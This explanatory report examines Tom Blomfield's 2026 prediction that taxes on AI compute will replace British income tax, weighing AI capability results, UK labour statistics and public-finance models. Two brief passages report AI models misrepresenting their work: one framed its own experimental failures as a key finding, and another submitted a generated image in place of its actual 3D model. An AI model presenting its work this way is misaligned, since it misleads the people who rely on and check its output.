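# Tom Blomfield's prediction that taxes on AI compute will replace income tax

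## What Blomfield predicted, and the tax he expects to disappear

In April 2026 the British entrepreneur Tom Blomfield predicted that income tax would disappear in five to six years, and that governments would raise money by taxing compute instead. Compute means the computing work behind artificial intelligence (AI) and the chips that do it. Income tax is the British state's largest single source of money. Blomfield argued that AI will take over the work for which people earn wages, so the state will have to raise its money from the machines. He made this argument in an interview with the journalist Robert Peston on the podcast *The Rest Is Money*, released on 12–13 April.

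Blomfield co-founded the payments firm GoCardless and the online bank Monzo, and before Monzo he was chief technology officer of a rival bank, Starling. He left Monzo in 2021, unhappy in the job and in poor mental health, according to Butcher's *Fintech founder has ominous observations about engineers on £100k salaries*. At the time of the interview he was a partner at Y Combinator, an American firm that invests in very young companies. In July 2026 he took leave to join the compute team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Constantin's *Monzo founder Tom Blomfield joins Anthropic* (2026) called the move an odd fit on the surface, since his career had been in consumer products and finance, not data centres. Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026) reported his departure on 25 November. This background doesn't make him an authority on public finance,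 but it also doesn't suggest that he was promoting his own interests, since he later joined a company that a compute tax would cost a lot of money.

Blomfield's prediction follows from a view of AI that he had already set out elsewhere, and someone who rejects that view has little reason to accept the prediction. Butcher describes him building a recipe website without writing any of the code himself ("I just sat laughing as the computer wrote code"). The Economist's *Tom Blomfield of Y Combinator* (2026), a February interview, reports his belief that AI will become good enough to outcompete humans at every job. Webull's *Partner At Y Combinator Takes Leave of Absence to Join Anthropic* quotes his statement on joining Anthropic that the world was entering "the early stages of recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

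### What he said, and what the headlines made of it

Blomfield predicted that income tax would end on a "five to six-year time horizon". Governments would tax compute ("data centers, inference tokens, whatever you want to call it") instead of human labour, and spend the proceeds on what income tax pays for now.

Most people will have seen a shorter version of the prediction. Rowe's *Income tax will be dead within five years*, for the radio station LBC, leaves out the sixth year. So does Sledge's *Income tax will become obsolete within five years* (2026), for GB News, whose headline puts those words in quotation marks as if Blomfield had said them. Agarwal's *AI could end income tax in 5 years* (2026) gives five years in the headline and "5-6 years" in the text. Rowe and Sledge also cut Blomfield's description of compute to "[meaning systems like] data centres".

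The missing year moves the deadline from April 2032 to April 2031, and the missing tokens change what is taxed. A tax on tokens falls on the use of AI rather than on buildings and machines in a particular place, as a tax on data centres does, so it might reach a British customer whose questions go to a computer in Iowa. Blomfield's "whatever you want to call it" could cover either tax. He named something to tax without settling on a design, so an objection to one kind of compute tax does not refute the prediction.

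Blomfield makes this prediction partly because he expects AI to become more broadly capable by the end of 2026. He told Peston that AI systems were already working "beyond university professor level" in some fields but were "very narrow geniuses". He said they would be "generalisable" by then, presumably meaning that the same ability would carry over to most kinds of mental work. He gave tax accounting as an example of a job that could soon need far fewer people (Rowe's account) or virtually none (Sledge's). Both journalists also mentioned a 35 per cent fall in adverts for entry-level jobs since late 2022, and OpenAI's suggestion, a week earlier, that governments rely more on taxing capital.

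His last reason is that "humans are not economically useful anymore", in the words Agarwal quotes, once there is superintelligent AI and "pervasive robotics". This goes much further than his other reasons because it includes plumbers and nurses as well as accountants. It depends on robots that are cheap, capable and everywhere, but the end-of-2026 date applies only to the software. If AI did most office work and people still did most physical work, the economy would lose many taxable wages but keep many others.

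### Compute, inference and tokens

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT starts out as an enormous set of numbers. During training, a company adjusts those numbers over weeks or months by running huge quantities of text through the model on specialised chips. Each time someone uses the trained model, chips run it to produce an answer, which is called inference. The model processes the question and produces the answer in tokens, which are small pieces of text or other data. A short common word is often a single token, and a long word is often several. Companies usually charge per token for using a model. Most training and inference takes place in data centres, which are buildings full of networked computers with their own power supply and cooling.

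A compute tax could apply to chips when a company buys them, to the data centre, to the hours the machines run, to the electricity they use for AI, or to the tokens customers pay for. A tax on the use of a model, whether per token or as a share of the price, is a token tax.

### Income tax and National Insurance

British income tax falls on much more than wages. *Income tax*, a guide from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the country's official forecaster of the public finances, lists wages and salaries, self-employed earnings, savings interest, rent, dividends, and pensions, including the state pension. Employers work out the tax for most employees and send it to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. The self-employed and some others calculate their own bill through self-assessment and mostly pay in the January after the tax year ends.

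The first £12,570 of a person's income is normally free of tax. The government has frozen that allowance until April 2031, so rising pay and pensions make more people liable for tax each year. HMRC projects 40.8 million taxpayers in 2026-27, up from 36.7 million in 2023-24, according to Professional Paraplanner's *Number of higher-rate taxpayers soars due to frozen thresholds* (2026). About 77 per cent of them pay only the basic rate, and another 7.7 million pay the higher rate. A further 1.3 million pay the top rate of 45 per cent, according to Suter's *Government's £121 billion stealth tax raid hits Brits* (2026).

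Many of these people do not depend on a job. IFA Magazine's *New HMRC figures show over 65s paying tax hits 10 million* gives 9.58 million taxpayers above state pension age in 2026-27, almost one in four. Some still work, but pensions, rent and dividends are taxable too. If AI took every job in Britain, income tax would lose most of its revenue, but millions of people would still pay it.

National Insurance is a separate tax that applies only to earnings from work. Employees pay it out of their wages, employers pay a further charge on top of those wages, and the self-employed pay it on their profits. In a podcast on the system's poor design, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute, asked why Britain needs two taxes on earnings.

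The distinction matters for reading Blomfield because "income tax" is not the same as a tax on "human labour". To stop taxing labour, Britain would have to abolish both National Insurance and income tax on work, but it could still tax a landlord's rent. Abolishing income tax altogether would end the tax on rent too, but could leave National Insurance in place.

In November 2025 the OBR estimated that income tax would raise £329 billion in 2025-26. That was 26.7 per cent of all government receipts, or about £11,450 per household. For 2026-27 the consumer organisation Which? cites an HMRC figure of £347 billion. This is probably the tax due on the year's incomes, not the cash received during the year. HMRC publishes both figures and explains that they differ partly because self-assessed tax comes in later. £347 billion would be about 26 per cent of the receipts the OBR now expects. VAT, the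 main tax on what people buy, should raise £186 billion this year and the tax on company profits £107 billion, so income tax raises more than both combined.

Rowe and Sledge both wrote that income tax and National Insurance together make up 42 per cent of government revenue. The official figure is a little higher. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, forecasts that National Insurance and income tax outside self-assessment will raise £516.3 billion in 2026-27, and self-assessed income tax another £63.4 billion. Together that is £579.7 billion, or 44 per cent of the £1,316 billion total. The same calculation gives 43 per cent for 2025-26. More than a third of the combined amount is National Insurance, which is left out of a headline about the death of income tax.

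The OBR's figures for the coming years show no sign of a decline:

| Financial year | Income tax and National Insurance (£ billion) | All receipts (£ billion) | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-26 | 533.8 | 1,231 | 43% |
| 2026-27 | 579.7 | 1,316 | 44% |
| 2027-28 | 613.0 | 1,392 | 44% |
| 2028-29 | 632.4 | 1,449 | 44% |
| 2029-30 | 667.0 | 1,513 | 44% |
| 2030-31 | 693.9 | 1,571 | 44% |

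The OBR expects the two taxes to raise about 19 per cent of GDP in 2031-32, the financial year that ends just as Blomfield's six years run out, up from about 18 per cent now. It bases its forecasts on announced government policy, so it could not have assumed that income tax would be abolished. It could have forecast a collapse in earnings if it expected one, but it did not.

### What has to happen by April 2032

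For the prediction to come true in the way Blomfield described, five things have to happen:

1. AI does most of the work for which people now earn money, including, on his account, physical work.
2. Taxable wages shrink as a result, and the lost income does not simply return to the income tax in another form, such as dividends.
3. Somebody designs a compute tax that the authorities can measure and collect, even when the computers are abroad.
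4. That tax raises enough. At today's scale this means about £347 billion a year to replace income tax, or £580 billion to replace National Insurance as well.
5. Governments prefer it to the other taxes they could raise, and repeal income tax instead of keeping both.

Rowe wrote that AI will make income tax "redundant", which skips the last of these steps. Even if few wages are left to tax, income tax remains law until Parliament repeals it, and a government short of money seems unlikely to give up a tax. The steps also have to happen in time. If each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole prediction has about a one in three chance of coming true.

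Blomfield didn't say what would count as his prediction coming true, so any test is a matter of judgement. Britain's tax year begins on 6 April, so 2032-33 is the last one to start within six years of the interview. The prediction would count as true if, by then, Britain no longer taxed wages through income tax or National Insurance, and a compute tax raised at least half of what income tax raises now. That half is about £175 billion in today's money, a little less than VAT raises. This test is generous to Blomfield because income tax could remain on rent, dividends and pensions.

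The prediction would be partly true if income tax still fell on wages but had dropped below a fifth of government revenue, while a compute tax brought in 5 per cent or more. On this year's receipts, 5 per cent is £66 billion, more than council tax raises. It would also be partly true if Britain stopped taxing wages and filled the gap with something else, such as a much higher VAT, because Blomfield would have been right about income tax disappearing but not about what replaced it. Anything less should count as false, including the outcome the OBR's forecast points to, in which income tax still brings in a quarter of government revenue and there is no compute tax.

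## Whether AI is replacing paid work fast enough

For the prediction to come true, AI first has to do most of the work that people are now paid to do. Blomfield expected AI to be "generalisable" by the end of 2026, which allows an early check on this part of his argument. With less than four weeks of the year left, he looks about half right. AI systems can attempt almost any task that people do at a computer, and they beat every human at some of these tasks. But an employer still can't give them a week of ordinary office work and use the result without checking it.

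### A near-perfect maths score and a cluttered chart

Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Research mathematicians wrote the problems, some of which would take a specialist days to solve, and a program can check the answers.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported much less impressive results. Hong works at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent.

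These scores overstate how usable the models' work is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round in which the two leading models scored 65 per cent, meaning their work met 65 per cent of the requirements on a checklist. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to copy but still drew a chart too crowded to read.

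The same technology can produce both results because the answer to a maths problem is much easier to check than a chart. Each FrontierMath problem is precisely stated and has a definite answer, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of similar problems and use a program to mark every attempt. No program can reliably check whether a chart is clear or a research plan is worth following. Office work also has to be right nearly every time, because someone has to find and fix each mistake.

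Epoch's result slightly understates what AI can do. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task once AI masters it, AI will always score as having mastered none of the tasks that remain. The best score also rose by 17 points in about a month.

Some close observers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as a person, has already arrived. Latent Space reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that "Greg", presumably OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, was saying so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick is more cautious and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" seems the right word, and employers care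 about the tasks AI does badly as well as those it does well.

### How much paid work AI can finish

Epoch tests AI on one employer's work. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using freelance projects that clients originally paid a professional to do, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An AI system succeeds on a project only if human judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began. Less than a year later Fable 5, which is older than the models in Epoch's November test, succeeded on 15.8 per cent.

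That still means AI fails on five projects out of six, but the odds of success rose about sevenfold in under a year, which is good evidence for Blomfield. If they rose sevenfold again in each of the next two years, AI would complete about 58 per cent of the projects after one year and 91 per cent after two. This extrapolation is rough because it uses so few points, and the remaining projects may be harder. Longer projects don't seem to be harder, though. Models did about as well on work that had taken a professional many hours as on short jobs, and they still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

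AI is also poor at judging this kind of work, which limits how far one AI can supervise another. The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader and tuned it to agree with human judges on older models. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a generated picture of a bathroom instead of a view of its own crude 3D model, which a grader would notice only by opening the model.

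Success rates are much higher on single tasks. Fortune (2026) reported an MIT study that scored AI's work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that someone could use it without edits. In late 2025 models reached a 7 on roughly 65 per cent of tasks, though their chance of a 9 never passed 50 per cent. The success rate for a whole project falls quickly as the number of tasks grows. If a project needs five tasks and AI has an independent 65 per cent chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole project only 12 per cent of the time. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, in the software that companies use for personnel, IT support and customer service. The best agent completed 51 per cent of the multi-step jobs, a rate between those for single tasks and whole projects.

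### British jobs and pay in late 2026

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, Britain would have fewer people in work, lower pay, or both. Its labour market is weak but has not collapsed. *Wage growth slows to 3.5 per cent as unemployment falls again* (Young, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.6 per cent in the three months to September, the lowest since April 2025. *Labour Market Briefing* (Vigar, 2026) puts the employment rate for people aged 16 to 64 at 75.4 per cent, up from 75.1 per cent a year earlier. Pay excluding bonuses was 3.5 per cent higher than a year before, or 0.4 per cent higher after inflation.

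Tax records give a worse picture of employment than those survey results. The September bulletin of the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) estimates that the number of employees on company payrolls fell by 145,000, or 0.5 per cent, in the year to August. EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026) reports a provisional fall of another 34,000 in October, to 30.2 million. The ONS considers the payroll count the more reliable measure of employees. Its household survey now reaches more people in work than it used to, which has probably exaggerated recent employment growth.

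With slightly fewer employees and 3.5 per cent higher pay, Britain's total wages grew by about 3 per cent in cash terms, roughly as fast as prices. Private-sector pay, where the effect of AI would probably appear first, has been growing more slowly. The ONS put its growth at 2.9 per cent for May to July, compared with 6.3 per cent in the public sector, where the timing of pay awards had raised the figure.

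Early in 2026 the investment bank Morgan Stanley warned that AI would hit jobs harder in Britain than in other countries. According to Sledge, the bank's reason was Britain's dependence on professional services, which he says made up 81 per cent of economic output. That is roughly the share of all services, including shops, schools, hospitals and pubs, and lawyers, accountants and consultants produce far less. Britain may still be unusually exposed because it has many such firms, but a 0.5 per cent fall in payrolls isn't the crisis that Morgan Stanley described.

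The most alarming British figure comes from the job site Adzuna, which counted 35 per cent fewer adverts for entry-level jobs in December 2025 than in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But British employers were still hiring heavily after the pandemic in late 2022. The ONS counted about 1.19 million vacancies of all kinds then and 718,000 in early 2026, a fall of 40 per cent. The two counts use different methods, but entry-level adverts don't seem to have fallen any faster than vacancies in general, so the Adzuna figure is weak evidence that AI is replacing beginners in particular.

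Employers had reasons besides AI to hire less. The Bank of England raised its interest rate from 3 per cent in November 2022 to 5.25 per cent the next summer. In April 2025 the government raised employers' National Insurance from 13.8 to 15 per cent and began charging it on pay above £5,000 instead of £9,100. That added about £750 a year to the cost of employing someone on £20,000. The minimum wage for workers aged 18 to 20 rose 16 per cent the same month. The ONS says the latest fall in vacancies came mainly from smaller businesses, which told it that higher labour and running costs were affecting their hiring.

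The kinds of jobs young people are losing also fit this explanation. Around a million young people are not in work, education or training, and Vigar quotes the economist Helen Gray on the 140,000 jobs lost in retail and hospitality in a year. Language models don't do the physical work in those sectors, such as serving drinks and stacking shelves. AI may be making things worse for graduates who hoped to join an accounting or software firm, but the British totals don't count them separately.

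### Studies that isolate the effect of AI

The best evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from American payroll records. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly data from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They compared workers in jobs that AI could largely do with workers of the same age in jobs it couldn't. In the November 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the least exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs kept their positions.

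The comparison controls for shocks that affect a whole firm, so a general rise in interest rates can't easily explain the gap. The tech industry's over-hiring during the pandemic might explain some of it, although the pattern remained when the economists excluded technology firms. Whatever the cause, the effect on total wages is small. If young workers in the most exposed jobs earn 2 per cent of all wages, a 16 per cent fall in their employment removes about 0.3 per cent of the total.

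Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations including accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3 per cent of their time. Their pay and hours did not change, and the estimates ruled out an average effect above 2 per cent.

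The two studies are compatible, because an employer who needs less work done can stop recruiting beginners without cutting anyone's pay, and this would barely change an average across all ages. Both studies cover earlier AI, so they can't show how agents that work alone for hours will affect employment. The Danish data end in 2024, when most people used AI by asking a chatbot questions, and the American data end in 2025.

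### Why the fall could be sudden

All of these figures are compatible with mass unemployment by 2032. If AI does 82 per cent of a job acceptably, the employer still needs someone to find and fix the rest. Once AI does nearly all of it acceptably, the employer no longer needs that person. In the earlier example of a project with five tasks, raising the success rate on each task from 65 to 95 per cent raises the whole project's from 12 to 77 per cent. Employment could therefore stay almost flat for years while AI improves steadily, and then drop. Hong and colleagues expect much larger economic effects as AI passes the human standard on more tasks.

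AI could then take over computer work quickly because software is easy to copy. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise calendars. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes a task. The previous model scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. Epoch AI published an estimate in October that the chips companies are installing could run more AI agents than the United States has workers. Another estimate, published in September, found that the price of AI is falling thirteenfold a year. The Remote Labor Index allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If prices kept falling thirteenfold a year, the same computing would cost about $12 after one year and less than $1 after two. A new company could start with almost no staff and undercut its rivals, so even firms that dislike the technology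 would have to adopt it.

In the last step of his argument, Blomfield says that if AI can do research, it can help design better robots and better AI, so automation would reach physical jobs some time after office jobs. He believes AI has already begun to speed up its own development, but in Epoch AI's newsletter in October, Owen and Bye answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research.

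Robots are the weakest part of this case because manufacturers have to build them first. Factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and most were fixed arms that could not clean a ward or rewire a house. If ten million British employees do work that needs hands, and one robot working day and night replaces four of them, Britain alone would need 2.5 million robots. That is nearly five years of worldwide installations at the 2024 rate. Production could grow very fast with AI's help, but that growth would have to start soon.

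### Why it could be slow

Most businesses are not close to handing whole jobs to AI. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025*, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only about 39 per cent reported any effect on operating profit. The survey dates from mid-2025, so both figures may have changed since.

Price holds back some of this use. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2, and they expect AI's impact to become more uneven across the economy. Price matters less if it keeps falling as fast as Epoch found. Other delays don't depend on price, such as deciding who is liable for a mistake or connecting an agent to a twenty-year-old payroll system.

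A fifth of British employees work for the state. The ONS counted 6.21 million public-sector workers in June, 33,000 more than a year earlier. Competitors can't drive an overstaffed state school or NHS hospital out of business, so ministers would have to decide to dismiss teachers and nurses and defend that decision to voters.

Past technology also created work. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor and colleagues, estimated that about 60 per cent of US workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. People would find new work again if AI left useful tasks that only humans could do, or that customers preferred a human to do. Blomfield would reply that a general AI could do the new tasks as well, and if he is right about its abilities, past job creation gives no reason to expect that people will find new work. The new job titles took 78 years to appear, however, and he is predicting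 what will happen in the next five.

### How fast wages would have to fall

Five years and four months remain until April 2032. For half of Britain's total wages to disappear in that time, they would have to fall by 12 per cent every year, starting now. If the fall begins later, it has to be steeper:

| When the fall begins | Yearly fall to lose half of wages | Yearly fall to lose 80% | Yearly fall to lose 90% |
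|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 12% | 26% | 35% |
| April 2028 | 16% | 33% | 44% |
| April 2030 | 29% | 55% | 68% |

Total wages are growing by about 3 per cent a year. If pay per person stayed the same, halving total wages would mean losing about 15 million employees, or 236,000 a month. Payrolls shrank by 145,000 in the whole year to August.

Ordinary recessions cause much smaller falls than this. In the recession that began in 2008, British employment fell by a little over 2 per cent from peak to trough. American wages and salaries fell by about 4 per cent in 2009. The Great Depression comes closer. Total pay in the United States fell by 42 per cent between 1929 and 1933, or nearly 13 per cent a year, though prices also fell by about a quarter, which softened the loss for those still in work. Halving British wages by 2032 would require a fall almost as steep as the Depression's, lasting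 more than a year longer, while prices are rising.

Work has stopped faster than that once in recent memory. By May 2020, weeks after the first lockdown began, the government's furlough scheme was covering 8.9 million British jobs. But the government had ordered much of the economy to close, and it paid most of those workers' wages. AI has not yet caused anything comparable, even in the jobs most exposed to it. The 16 per cent relative fall in employment among young Americans in those jobs took nearly three years, or about 6 per cent a year, half the slowest rate in the table.

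## How lost wages would become lost tax

When an employer stops paying a worker's wages, the state may still collect tax on that money. It often becomes profit, which Britain also taxes. The amount of tax lost depends on where the money goes and how heavily the state can tax it there.

### The tax on one job

Suppose a firm employs an accountant on £60,000 in 2026-27. The accountant pays about £11,400 in income tax and £3,200 in National Insurance, and the firm pays another £8,250 in National Insurance. The firm then replaces the accountant with AI software that costs £8,250 a year, so its profit rises by exactly £60,000. Corporation tax, the tax on company profits, takes 25 per cent. The firm pays the remaining £45,000 to its shareholders as dividends, and the state's total then depends on who those shareholders are:

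| Who receives the money | Income tax | National Insurance | Corporation tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant, as wages | £11,400 | £11,500 | £0 | £22,900 |
| A British shareholder on the higher rate | £16,100 | £0 | £15,000 | £31,100 |
| A British shareholder on the basic rate | £4,800 | £0 | £15,000 | £19,800 |
| A foreign investor or a pension fund | £0 | £0 | £15,000 | £15,000 |

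If a well-paid British shareholder gets the money, the state collects more than it did from the accountant, and even income tax receipts go up. But foreign investors own more than half of the shares in Britain's listed companies and generally pay no British tax on their dividends. Pension funds pay none either, although their members pay income tax on their pensions later. So the state would probably lose money on most jobs that AI replaced. It would always lose the National Insurance, so National Insurance is more vulnerable to AI than income tax is.

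The firm might not keep the £60,000. If its rivals bought the same software, competition would push down accountants' fees, and the firm's clients would gain instead. The state would then tax the money only when the clients made more profit or spent the savings on something else.

### The most a tax on wages can raise

The same thing can happen across a whole economy. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. It has stayed near 55 per cent in Britain since the mid-1980s, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (July 2026). The rest goes mostly to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software.

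The economists Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, worked out how much a tax on labour could raise as labour's share of output falls. If capital's share is α, labour's share is 1 − α, and a tax on labour at rate τ raises τ(1 − α) of output. A higher rate takes more of each pound of wages, but it also makes people work less, which shrinks output. ε measures how strongly they respond. If ε is 0.5, a 10 per cent cut in take-home pay makes people work about 5 per cent less.

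The total raised is greatest where the gain from a slightly higher rate exactly equals the loss from people working less. In the model this happens at a rate of 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by labour's share gives the revenue as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, the results are:

| Capital's share (α) | Labour's share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
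|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 95% | 10% |

The revenue falls towards zero as capital's share approaches 100 per cent, however high the tax rate. The exact value of ε matters little when capital's share is that high. When labour gets only 10 per cent of output, doubling ε from 0.5 to 1 lowers the maximum revenue from 9.5 to 9.1 per cent.

These figures are ceilings in a simplified model, not forecasts. The model has a single tax rate for everyone and a fixed amount of capital, and nobody emigrates or hides income. No sensible government would aim for the ceiling, because at a rate of 77 per cent, people in the model work about half as much as they would with no tax, and output is about a third lower.

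Income tax and National Insurance now raise about 18 per cent of GDP. With ε at 0.5, the ceiling doesn't fall that low until the labour share is about 20 per cent, but the taxes would become very hard to bear well before then. To raise 18 per cent of GDP from a labour share of 30 per cent, the state would have to take about 60 per cent of all earnings, including those of the lowest paid. It now takes about a third. (Both figures are slightly too high, because some income tax comes from pensions and investments.) The formula therefore supports Blomfield's prediction if the labour share collapses, but a moderate fall would still leave plenty of earnings to tax.

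### A smaller share of a larger economy

The labour share can fall without wages falling. If output doubles while the labour share halves, total wages stay the same, and so does the tax on them. Korinek and Lockwood expect AI that could do nearly all work to raise output dramatically, and say total earnings could rise or fall.

Growth would have to be extremely fast to protect wages by April 2032. The table shows how far Britain's labour share could fall from 55 per cent by then before total wages, after inflation, dropped below today's level:

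| Yearly growth of the economy | Size in April 2032 (today = 100) | Labour share that keeps wages level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 108 | 51% |
| 3.3% | 119 | 46% |
| 10% | 166 | 33% |
| 14% | 201 | 27% |

The OBR expects long-run growth of about 1.5 per cent a year. China's economy grew about 14 per cent in 2007, its best year this century. So if AI halved the labour share within Blomfield's six years, total wages would almost certainly fall, unless AI also made the economy grow faster than any large economy ever has for that long.

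A slower change is much less dangerous. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that opposes taxes on AI compute. Its paper *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) calculates how far the American labour share would have to fall to push tax revenue below its starting level. In its model, the share would have to fall from 57 to about 52 per cent in a single year, or to about 21 per cent within ten years. ITIF considers this close to implausible, since the share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 per cent from the 1950s to 2023.

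The 21 per cent figure is too reassuring because ITIF's growth rate, about 4.5 per cent a year, includes inflation. After ten years of inflation, the same number of dollars buys a government much less. With growth of 2 per cent after inflation, the same model gives about 39 per cent. On the other hand, ITIF overstates the danger by counting no extra tax from the profits that replace the wages. Its argument also relies on displaced workers finding new jobs, which Blomfield's prediction rules out.

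### Whose wages disappear

Income tax takes a larger share of high incomes than of low ones, so the loss depends heavily on which workers AI replaces. An employee on £30,000 outside Scotland pays £3,486 in income tax this year, and one on £150,000 pays £53,703. Replacing the higher earner costs the state about as much income tax as replacing 15 people on £30,000, who together earn three times as much. According to HMRC's statistics, the top 1 per cent of taxpayers have for years paid more than a quarter of all income tax, and the top tenth about 60 per cent.

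AI seems to have affected young workers first, and they pay relatively little income tax. The OBR estimates that the average person's income tax bill rises until about the age of 45. A firm that stops hiring 22-year-olds therefore barely changes this year's receipts, although the state also loses the larger tax bills they would have paid in their forties. If AI affected senior lawyers, bankers and managers in the same way, receipts would fall quickly even if most people kept their jobs.

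AI could also increase income tax revenue while it puts people out of work. Suppose a company dismisses the employee on £30,000 and gives the whole salary to the manager on £150,000, who can now do both jobs with AI. Total pay is still £180,000, but the income tax on it rises from about £57,200 to £67,200. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* explains that a shift of income towards the top also increases federal revenue in the United States if policies stay the same.

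The tax loss also depends on whether wages fall through job losses or pay cuts. If 6 per cent of workers on £30,000 lose their jobs, the state loses 6 per cent of the group's income tax. If they all keep their jobs but take a 6 per cent pay cut, it loses about 10 per cent, because the tax-free allowance stays the same and the whole cut comes out of taxed pay. In October the OBR estimated that if earnings were about 6 per cent below its forecast in 2031-32, income tax and National Insurance would raise £50 billion less, about 7 per cent of what it expects from them.

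Income tax receipts would fall in cash terms if total pay shrank and the lost pay didn't become someone else's taxable income. A fall in labour's share of national income would not by itself reduce them.

### Pensions, rent and dividends

If nobody earned wages, income tax would fall mainly on pensioners, landlords and shareholders. The full state pension is about £12,550 this year, just below the tax-free allowance, so someone with no other income pays nothing. Someone who also draws £20,000 a year from a private pension pays about £4,000, the same as an employee on £32,500. If the 9.58 million taxpayers above state pension age pay £4,000 each on average, they contribute about £38 billion, or 11 per cent of all income tax. This estimate is rough because some of them still have jobs and a few have very large incomes.

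Governments would still collect tax on private pensions for decades after wages disappeared, because people now in their forties have already saved for retirement. This revenue might even grow, since pension funds own shares and many pensions would be worth more if AI made companies much more profitable. But people who never had a wage could not build up a workplace pension, so the revenue would eventually run out.

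The income tax landlords pay on their profit from letting depends on wages, because most tenants pay their rent out of what they earn. If millions of tenants lost their jobs, rents would fall unless the government paid more in housing benefits. If it did, part of the tax on rent would come from the government's own spending.

Dividends would be the natural replacement for wages as a source of income tax, because AI would increase the profits they are paid from. Shareholders pay between 10.75 and 39.35 per cent on dividends above a small allowance. But a company can keep its profits instead. If its share price then rises, British shareholders owe no tax on the gain until they sell. They then pay capital gains tax, which is separate from income tax and is expected to raise only £26 billion this year.

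The OBR expects self-assessed income tax, which includes most of the tax on dividends and rent, to grow from £63 billion this year to £94 billion in 2031-32. Some of that revenue would also be lost without work, because it includes tax on the profits of self-employed plumbers, designers and consultants. Part of the increase comes from rule changes, including one that moves some tax out of the payroll system.

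### The OBR's scenario for Britain

The best British estimate of the whole effect comes from a short analysis of AI, the labour share and tax in the OBR's July report. The report's main projections assume that labour's share of income stays about the same. Following the economist Daron Acemoglu, the report gives three ways AI could change that. AI can replace workers, which moves income to the owners of the AI. It can make workers more productive, which raises both wages and profits, so the effect on labour's share is unclear. And it can create new jobs, which raises labour's share if those jobs need many people. The OBR estimates that over ten years AI could replace the work of about 10 per cent of the British labour force and assist another 30 per cent.

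To show what a large shift would do, the OBR compares two scenarios. In both, GDP is the same:

| | Wages and salaries in 2075-76 | Tax in 2075-76 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% of GDP | about 38% of GDP |
| Reduced labour share | 20% of GDP | just under 35% of GDP |

(Wages and salaries are 40 per cent of GDP, while the labour share is 55 per cent, because the labour share also includes employers' contributions and the income of the self-employed.)

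At average tax rates of 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits, moving 20 per cent of GDP from wages to profits would reduce tax revenue by 3.8 per cent of GDP. Tax on wages would fall by 9.2 per cent of GDP, and tax on profits would rise by 5.4 per cent of GDP. In today's economy, the loss would be about £120 billion a year, a little more than corporation tax raises.

This is a large loss, but it takes 45 years and amounts to only a tenth of all tax, even after half of all wages have disappeared. The OBR says a fall of this size is at the upper end of those most researchers have considered, though Korinek and Lockwood consider bigger ones.

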